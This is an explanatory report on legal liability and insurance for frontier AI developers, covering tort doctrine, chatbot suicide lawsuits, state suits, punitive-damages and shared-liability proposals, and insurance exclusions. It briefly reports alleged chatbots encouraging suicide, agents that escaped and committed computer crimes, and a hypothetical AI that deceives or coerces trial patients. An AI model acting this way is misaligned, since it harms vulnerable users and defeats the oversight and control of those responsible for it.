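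True strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts usually consider a narrow question in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. They would similarly ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood model.

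Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability. They also tend not to apply that liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. This limit could protect a developer that publishes its model weights more than one that keeps the model on its own servers, because the second developer arguably never gives up control of the model.

A US court would almost certainly consider a negligence claim against a frontier developer. It might well allow a product liability claim about the design of a consumer app, but it would probably refuse to impose the strict liability that applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. The law on product claims has changed quickly. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Chambers'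 *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) finds that judges have since extended reasoning from social media cases to chatbots, looking at how an app works and how the company designed it. But every state has its own tort law, and most claims settle before a court can clarify it.

### The obstacles to winning

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

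Those suits also involve a criminal who comes between the developer and the victim. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for a crime committed with factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could foresee the misuse. Frontier developers can't easily call misuse in general unforeseeable, because their own safety frameworks list the crimes they worry about, but one man's plan is much harder to foresee. Some courts have protected gun makers even when anyone could foresee the crime, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society or hard for judges to manage.

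Causation is hard to prove because nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. A plaintiff may be able to use a chat log to prove what the model wrote, but must usually also show that a precaution would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. Suppose a better filter would have prevented 40 of 100 similar deaths. Each family can show only a 40% chance that the filter would have saved its relative, so all 100 could lose, even though 40 people died because the developer didn't use it. Several companies may also share the blame, since one may train the model, another fine-tune it and a third build the app.

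Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits liability for speech. Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits a chatbot's developer less naturally than a social network, because a chatbot writes its own answers. In *Bouck*, a case about a social media platform, a judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the platform's AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

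Business customers may also be limited by their own contracts, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If a company pays $200,000 a year for an AI model that destroys $5 million of its data, such a cap would limit its recovery to 4% of the loss. The cap doesn't bind third parties who never signed the contract, so they may be able to claim more than a customer.

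### What the courts have decided

Most of what people know about AI developers' liability comes from claims that no court has tested at trial.

| Case | Harm or conduct at issue | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A teenager's suicide | Early ruling mostly for the mother, then a settlement |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A teenager's suicide | Allegations |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A murder-suicide | Procedural ruling that lets the case continue |
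| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety | Allegations |
| Four advocacy groups v. five developers | AI agents out of control | Allegations |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Use of pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement |

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to it and that a character based on *Game of Thrones* encouraged him to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

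According to the Free Speech Center, Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", though she accepted that users have a right to receive it. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly built the original model and helped integrate its technology into the app. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

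At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could win if she proved them. The parties settled before a jury could decide the facts.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between an app's design and its expression "completely nonsensical", because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app says to people. He also notes that an Illinois court had rejected similar claims against Roblox, an online game platform, on First Amendment grounds. Part of his objection is strong, because a chatbot that encourages suicide does its harm through words, and a filter to stop it would have to act on those words. Age checks and a way to report abuse are easier to separate from the conversation, but Goldman argues that the First Amendment also prevents the government from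 requiring age checks online.

If other courts follow Conway's ruling on Google, developers that sell access to their models may be liable for harm caused by apps that other companies build. That would give developers a reason to check who their customers are.

The California cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. In *Lyons*, a federal judge ruled in April only that the case could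 run alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

### Suits by states and campaigners

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with eight coordinated suits. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, especially for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

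These claims rest largely on deception, so they avoid some of the obstacles in tort. A state can generally act against a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular death. Beyond chatbot conversations, all eight suits raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, citing the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. This is the closest any state has come to suing over the loss-of-control risks that safety frameworks address.

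Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November jointly with Public Citizen and two other campaign groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and that the company took days to notice. They also allege incidents at other targets, including one at an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

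The campaign groups want an injunction, a court order requiring a company to do something or stop doing it. Unlike damages, an injunction can prevent harm directly. Their case is still difficult, because California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to show that it lost money or property, and most of the danger they describe is in the future.

### A $1.5 billion settlement

A frontier developer can face a very large bill under general law. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in which authors accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

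The settlement covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. The authors had advantages that most injured people lack. They could identify the copied books, and US copyright law lets a court award a fixed sum for each work, so they did not have to prove how much each author had lost. Someone who becomes delusional because of a chatbot has to prove that the chatbot caused the delusion and how much they lost as a result. The case is therefore good evidence that courts can threaten developers with enormous payments, but weak evidence that they will do so for safety failures.

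### What the companies changed after being sued

On the day the Raines sued, 26 August 2025, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls the next month. The Raines allege that OpenAI was already using technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this is a strong argument under Hand's rule, because adapting an existing tool would probably cost little.

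Character.AI made a more expensive change in November 2025, when it gave up part of its business by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits were probably one cause, but the company also faced political pressure. Garcia (2025) had testified to a Senate committee in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October.

A court can also act quickly when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker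 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. But unlike this woman, a future victim of an AI-designed computer worm would not know who was behind the threat or which tool that person had used.

### What disclosure brings out

If a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand evidence from the other, in a stage American lawyers call discovery. A plaintiff can ask for internal emails, test results, chat logs and records of who approved a release, and can question employees under oath. A judge can order the developer to produce documents it would rather keep private, including information it chose not to publish in a system card.

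Internal warnings are especially useful to plaintiffs. Garcia alleged that Google had decided not to launch the Character.AI model in 2021 and that employees had worried that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway accepted that these allegations were enough, at that stage, to infer that Google knew the product was defective. Full disclosure could also have helped Google if it showed that someone later fixed the problem.

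The public may see little of this evidence. Judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement can end the case before any documents come out at trial. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that companies will investigate their risks less thoroughly or avoid writing down what they find, because a victim's lawyer could use the record against them. A developer that releases a model despite alarming test results looks worse in court than one that never ran the test. Making the tests compulsory could correct this, but it would take a new law.

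### Where the threat of a lawsuit works best

Liability works best for harms that are frequent, visible and traceable. When the same harm happens often, courts can settle the rules and companies can estimate what carelessness will cost them. Chatbot injuries fit this description fairly well. Families know that someone died, and the chat log often records what the chatbot wrote. Lawyers can also reuse evidence and arguments from one case in the next.

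A developer may expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes. Suppose one feature injures 200 people a year and costs each of them $500,000, or $100 million in total. If one victim in ten sues and wins, the company pays $10 million a year. A fix that prevented these injuries for $30 million a year would save society more than three times its cost, but the company would lose money by making it. If half the victims won, the company would pay $50 million a year, and the fix would save it money. Coordinated cases help because they make it cheaper to sue.

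Liability is much weaker when harm is rare, hard to trace, or spread so thinly that each victim loses too little to justify a lawsuit.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gap until lawmakers pass good regulation, and support that regulation afterwards. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main way to govern AI. Both sides agree that existing tort law is inadequate, that companies understand their models better than regulators do, and that lawsuits cannot deal with harms such as election interference.

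Weil considers the central problem to be that developers don't pay for the risks they impose on other people. Liability makes them pay and leaves them to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that the threat of damages can improve safety, but they doubt that developers will reliably have to pay. Victims may be unable to prove causation, and judges and juries may not understand the technology.

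Weil proposes strict liability, under which a court would not have to decide what reasonable care requires. This deals well with the problem of expertise but helps less with causation, because a victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

They also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could discourage useful work, since developers would pay for the harm they cause without being able to charge for all the good they do. Weil replies that governments can subsidize the benefits directly and that companies should slow down when the risks exceed the benefits. He adds that negligence law requires only well-established precautions, while strict liability rewards companies for inventing better ones. In the hacking test above, a 0.5% chance of escape remains after the developer installs the second layer, which means an expected loss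 of $2 million. Victims bear that loss under negligence law, but strict liability shifts it to the developer, which would then gain from finding a cheaper way to contain the model.

Weil is persuasive about inventing precautions, which matters a lot when nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Subsidies are a weaker answer because a government would have to identify the benefits before paying for them.

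Whether tort law can keep pace with AI is also disputed. Tort cases can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that leave the law unclear, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. Weil wants legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that the most reckless company may be the one that wrongly believes its model is safe, and the threat of damages will not deter it. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he proposes extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

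Most of Weil's answers would need legislation. Courts could adopt strict liability on their own, but Weil says litigation may move too slowly, and compulsory insurance for AI developers would require a law aimed at AI. His case for making liability the centrepiece is therefore mostly a case for one kind of regulation. Without AI regulation, a developer would face the slower and less certain tort law that van der Merwe and colleagues describe.

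## Why liability weakens as the harm grows

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm it caused, but the developer cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Such a company has too little reason to prevent very large harms, because it considers only the part of the loss it would have to pay for.

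### A precaution the company will decline

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance for $200 million a year.

| | Loss in a disaster | Cut in yearly risk | Average yearly saving | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Society** | $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points | $500 million | $200 million |
| **Company** | $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points | $50 million | $200 million |

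On average, the precaution would save society two and a half times its cost, so skipping it is clearly negligent under Learned Hand's rule. But the company can lose no more than $100 billion in court, so the precaution would save it only a quarter of the cost, and it declines. Only a company with more than $400 billion to lose would gain by paying for the precaution.

If the same $200 million halved the size of the disaster instead of its probability, society would still save $500 million a year. The company would save nothing, because $500 billion of harm would bankrupt it just as $1 trillion would. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. This gap is serious for AI because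 safeguards such as an emergency shutdown work by keeping an accident small.

The risk of bankruptcy also encourages care slightly by making it cheaper, since a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees with Shavell that this matters little for rare disasters. In the example, it reduces the $200 million cost by about $100,000. Trout also reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause take less care.

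### Whether today's developers could pay

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he takes as the most that commercial insurers could cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and some companies hold several.

In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion, while many startups would go bankrupt. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money from investors or might lose those investors.

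Anthropic has since become much richer. Its October 2026 share filing shows that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It could pay Trout's $20 billion six times over. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, according to its accounts on edgar.tools. Its operating income for the third quarter of 2026 was $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so it earns $20 billion in about six weeks at that rate.

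Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, reaches a different conclusion. He treats inability to pay as one of three main reasons developers invest too little in safety, along with competition and slow regulators. But he is considering much larger harms. He argues that AI could cause something worse than Hurricane Katrina or the coronavirus pandemic, and cites estimates that Katrina did $125 billion in damage and the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

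| Harm | Size | Share Anthropic could pay from the money it holds | Share Alphabet could pay from cash and securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's limit of insurability | $20 billion | All | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | All, barely | All, barely |
| The worked example | $1 trillion | 13% | 13% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost | $16 trillion | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Trout and Friedman therefore disagree less than they seem to. The richest developers can pay for a very bad accident, so the threat of damages should influence them for harms up to at least $100 billion or so, but no developer could pay for a pandemic.

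The table understates what Alphabet could raise, since it can also borrow and sell shares. It raised $41.1 billion that way in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). But it needed much of that money, because it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other investments, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

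A developer's ability to pay victims would probably shrink after a disaster. Some of the suppliers and lenders behind those commitments would compete with the victims for the same money, and investors would pay much less for the company's shares.

Trout goes further and doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had previously argued that it was. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He concludes that competition and overconfidence matter more.

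This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judgment-proof theory also predicts little change here. If a company can already raise $20 billion, requiring it to hold that sum adds little to what it stands to lose. A $1 trillion liability would make the thought experiment a better test.

Trout's point about competition is stronger for startups that lose money. A startup that expects to fail unless it wins the race has less reason to fear a lawsuit that might bankrupt it years later. He cites economic models in which being unable to pay damages makes companies less careful, and fear of commercial failure reduces their care further.

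### Limits that wealth does not cure

Suppose a developer could pay the whole $1 trillion. If it were certain to have to pay, the precaution would save it $500 million a year on average, so it would spend the $200 million. But if it thought the chance of having to pay was below 40%, the precaution would save it less than $200 million a year on average, and it would again decline.

Delay has a similar effect. If damages come ten years after the disaster and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the $500 million saving is worth only $193 million today. The managers who turned down the precaution may also have left by then. Trout cites sociological research finding that managers are hard to hold accountable for preventing very rare accidents because they keep their posts for only a few years.

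The most severe harms could make lawsuits impossible, even if the developer has the money to pay damages. Human extinction would leave no claimants or courts, and a smaller catastrophe could destroy the records and institutions needed to bring a case.

At the other extreme, a harm can be large in total but too small for each victim to pursue. If a model's bad financial advice costs 20 million people $50 each, it does $1 billion of damage, but hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $50. A class action can combine the claims, but only if people notice the loss and their cases are similar enough.

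Victims may also struggle to establish the cause of a harm when many systems contribute to it. Suppose AI agents from five developers all sell the same shares within a minute and the market crashes. If four sets of agents would have been enough to cause the crash, each developer can truthfully say that it would have happened without its own agents. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds a case in which the chain of causes is too long for liability to apply. A leading company publishes details of how it trained a model, rivals catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. The publication may have made an accident more likely, but no court could sensibly hold the first company liable for that accident.

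Weil also notes that a foreign developer may ignore a judgment if it has few assets in the victims' country. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages. Liability would therefore have little influence on a frontier developer that the state had taken over.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the threat of damages discourages developers from investigating risks, and a developer's ability to pay doesn't solve that problem either. One of those colleagues, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues in The ALI Adviser that no change in legal doctrine would adequately solve it. He still defends negligence law for AI, but wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers before harm occurs.

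### When a government would step in

A developer may also expect the government to bear part of the loss, which Trout calls charity hazard. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, and companies that know this have less reason to be careful. The best-known example is the belief before the 2008 financial crisis that some banks were too big to fail.

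Trout argues that for this problem to arise in AI, the disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry critical to the economy or national security. He thinks the possible disasters easily meet the first condition and that the second is becoming more likely. A developer whose models run inside hospitals, banks and the armed forces would be very hard to shut down.

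The effect on the developer depends on whom the government helps. If the company has already lost everything, public money for the victims doesn't reduce what it pays. But a loan or contract that keeps the company in business also protects its shareholders. In the worked example, the precaution would save the company $25 million a year instead of $50 million if there were a 50% chance of a full rescue. A government can also weaken deterrence without a bailout if it pays to contain an accident and never recovers the cost.

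The evidence that this would happen is mixed. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little sign of charity, although the companies responsible had relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster might turn the public against the industry and bring strict regulation instead of a rescue. A developer that expects a backlash has more reason to be careful, so the rescue problem is most serious for companies that a government thinks it cannot do without.

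### Punitive damages for near misses

Legal scholars have proposed several fixes, but none is part of the no-regulation baseline. Weil's best-known proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would use punitive damages in small accidents to make a developer pay for the large ones it risked. Punitive damages are added to compensation for the victim's own losses, and courts normally award them only for especially bad conduct. Weil would allow them even without malice or recklessness.

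He sets out the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *S* is the punitive award to one victim.
- *N* is the expected harm, at the time of the decision to train or release the system, that no court could make the developer pay for.
- *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
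- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the harms that courts could compensate.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they become ill. The harm is survivable, and it reveals that the system does not share its developer's aims.

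Suppose the developer in the worked example has an expected harm of $1 billion a year (0.1% of $1 trillion) and could pay only a tenth of that, so *N* is $900 million. Its system injures 20 patients, who lose $2 million each, and this matches the total harm the developer should have expected. Ten were victims of deception, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and ten were victims of ordinary dosing errors, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2, so the average *E*ₚ is 0.6.

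- Each deceived patient gets $900 million × 2/40 × 1/0.6, or $75 million.
- Each patient with a dosing error gets $900 million × 2/40 × 0.2/0.6, or $15 million.

Together the awards come to $900 million, which equals the part of the risk that the developer would otherwise have ignored. By halving the catastrophic risk, the $200 million precaution now saves the company $450 million in expected punitive damages as well as the original $50 million. The company gains as much as society does, so it buys the precaution.

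One objection is that developers would work hard to prevent small accidents and do little about the large risk. A developer could train a model never to deceive patients in a drug trial without changing how it behaves when the stakes are higher. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings, and replies that the formula should put heavy weight on *E*ₚ.

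Weil's second answer is that, under the formula, a developer that prevents half of the small injuries but leaves the large risk alone owes the same total in punitive damages, because each remaining victim's share of *C*ₜ doubles. But a developer that eliminates all compensable injuries pays nothing, however dangerous its model is. Weil concedes that his approach also fails for risks that give no warning.

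The awards could also become too large to collect. If one values each of the eight billion people alive at $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction makes *N* $80 billion. At one in 100,000, *N* is $800 billion, which makes a developer worth $100 billion judgment-proof again.

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would also have to estimate *N* and the links between small and large risks with very little evidence. Weil suggests basing these estimates on safety tests of the model, but Trout expects juries' estimates to vary so widely that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

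Trout would instead have the government insure developers of large models and charge them a compulsory, risk-based fee for each training run. Developers would pay before anyone was hurt, so the scheme would not depend on a warning accident. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, each respondent's best strategy is then to answer honestly, as long as most of the others do. Even a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so for the worst risks the fee would work only as a deterrent.

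### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would make all frontier developers liable when one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for. That company would pay first, usually until it had nothing left, and the others would cover the rest, with shares based on how risky each one is. Friedman would estimate that risk from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI. He models the plan on the state funds through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

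This would give rivals a reason to watch one another. Suppose the developer in the worked example has four equally risky rivals that could together pay $500 billion. Halving its risk would save them $250 million a year on average, so they would gain even if they paid for the $200 million precaution themselves. They might also demand independent audits or share tools for controlling models, and the law could exempt such agreements from competition rules. They might insure one another too. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutual insurers although they compete for clients.

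Spreading the loss could make a developer more careless (moral hazard). Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. The company then has as much to lose as it does today, and its rivals also check its work.

A harder problem is that each rival would save only $62.5 million a year, so none would pay for the precaution on its own, and each would prefer the others to do the monitoring. The American nuclear industry offers some evidence of this. In 1975 Congress made reactor operators share the losses from a major accident beyond a first layer of insurance, but they would pay their share only after an accident. Trout points out that the operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began to pay premiums to a joint insurer in advance.

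The way Friedman measures risk could also weaken the incentive. If a company's share depends on its computing power and revenue, better safeguards would not reduce it. Rivals would also owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable, so victims would still have to prove negligence and causation, which is already difficult.

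## Insurers as private regulators

A liability insurer charges a company a premium and promises in return to pay damages the company owes, up to a limit, so the insurer has its own reason to want the company to be careful. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how insurers have acted on this incentive in other industries. Fire insurers founded the body that drafts America's model fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

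But a company whose insurer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, and insurers may decline to cover AI at all.

### How insurance changes a client's incentives

Insurers can charge a risky client more, refuse a client that lacks basic safeguards, and send auditors to check that the safeguards work. They can also set a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays. Because they see claims from many companies, they can learn which precautions prevent losses and share what they learn. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that insurers sometimes invest in safety research, as car insurers have done on headlight design, because they profit when their clients have fewer accidents.

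The opposite effect is moral hazard, in which a developer has less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $300 million claim, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $3 million a year, but the developer's share of that saving depends on its insurance.

| Insurance | Developer's average yearly saving | Does it spend the $2 million? |
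|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Yes |
| Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| $100 million deductible, fixed premium | $1 million | No |
| Full cover, premium matched to the risk | $3 million | Yes |

The developer would buy the precaution only if the deductible exceeded $200 million, which would leave the developer bearing most of the loss. Matching the premium to the risk works better, because the precaution then cuts the premium from $6 million to $3 million, before the insurer's costs and profit.

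This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless developers the same price. The careful ones may then decide the policy is a bad deal and leave, so the insurer ends up with the riskiest clients, a problem economists call adverse selection.

### Trout's two-step framework

Insurance can also make a company more careful than the threat of a lawsuit would. A startup worth $50 million that faces the same $300 million claim can lose only $50 million. The precaution would save the startup an average of $500,000 a year, less than it costs, so the startup declines. If the startup had to hold $300 million of cover at a price matched to its risk, the precaution would cut its premium by $3 million, and the startup would pay for the precaution.

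The startup would not buy this policy voluntarily, though, because the precaution and the lower premium would together cost it $5 million, while without insurance it expects to lose only $1 million a year.

Trout generalizes from cases like this. He asks when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, even after allowing for moral hazard. He first looks for distortions that insurance could correct, which determine how much good it could do, and then asks whether insurers have the ability and motive to correct them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and might gain from the compulsory cover he recommends, although the company did not fund his research.

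He finds other distortions among frontier developers besides inability to pay, competition and overconfidence. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. Safety research is also expensive, and rivals can use the results. Suppose a $10 million project would save each of five developers $3 million. None would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $15 million.

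Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers can stop buying from a company whose product harms them, but the market does much less to protect other people from a rare disaster.

Whether insurers achieve any of this depends on the types of client, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Trout accepts that insurers have often failed. Some have set prices too low to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk. His framework therefore does not predict that every kind of AI insurance will make developers safer. It also implies that insurance could help most with catastrophes, but ordinary policies typically exclude them.

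### Exclusions for generative AI

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to other people. Many insurers build their policies from standard forms published by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

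| Form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as libel. "Products and completed operations" insurance covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished.

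Suppose a heater manufacturer's installation chatbot gives a customer bad wiring advice and the house burns down. The chatbot also falsely tells another customer that the head of a rival firm is a convicted fraudster. CG 40 47 would leave the company to pay for both mistakes. CG 40 48 would remove cover for the libel but not for the fire. If the company had a separate products policy, CG 35 08 could remove cover for the fire from that policy.

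All three forms define generative AI so broadly that almost any modern chatbot or coding assistant would qualify. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", the forms define it as a learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses".

Insurers usually need permission from state regulators to use such forms. CSIS, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026. More than 60 insurers had filed such requests in 2026, mostly using the ISO forms.

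An insurer that gets approval for the exclusion may not use it. AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to apply it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, had predicted that 95% would do so immediately, but Testudo benefits if businesses believe this. Insurers have a reason to hesitate, since customers may prefer a rival whose policy still covers AI.

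Some exclusions go further than ISO's. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote one for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

The overall gap in cover is hard to measure. According to CSIS, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reproduced a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This does not necessarily mean the gap is large, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If exactly one type of policy covered each risk, 98 combinations would still be excluded. The chart does show that a business needs to check which policy covers which risk.

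For now, many older policies still cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it. This "silent cover" does little for safety, because the client has less to lose if the insurer may have to pay for an accident, and the insurer has not asked about the AI or charged for the risk. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, which CSIS cites, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover.

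### Specialist cover for businesses that use AI

A small market is growing to fill the gaps. Most of it serves businesses that use AI, not the developers that train frontier models.

| Insurer | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if an AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy | Covers only the agreed measure |
| Armilla | Cover for underperformance, false answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million per client |
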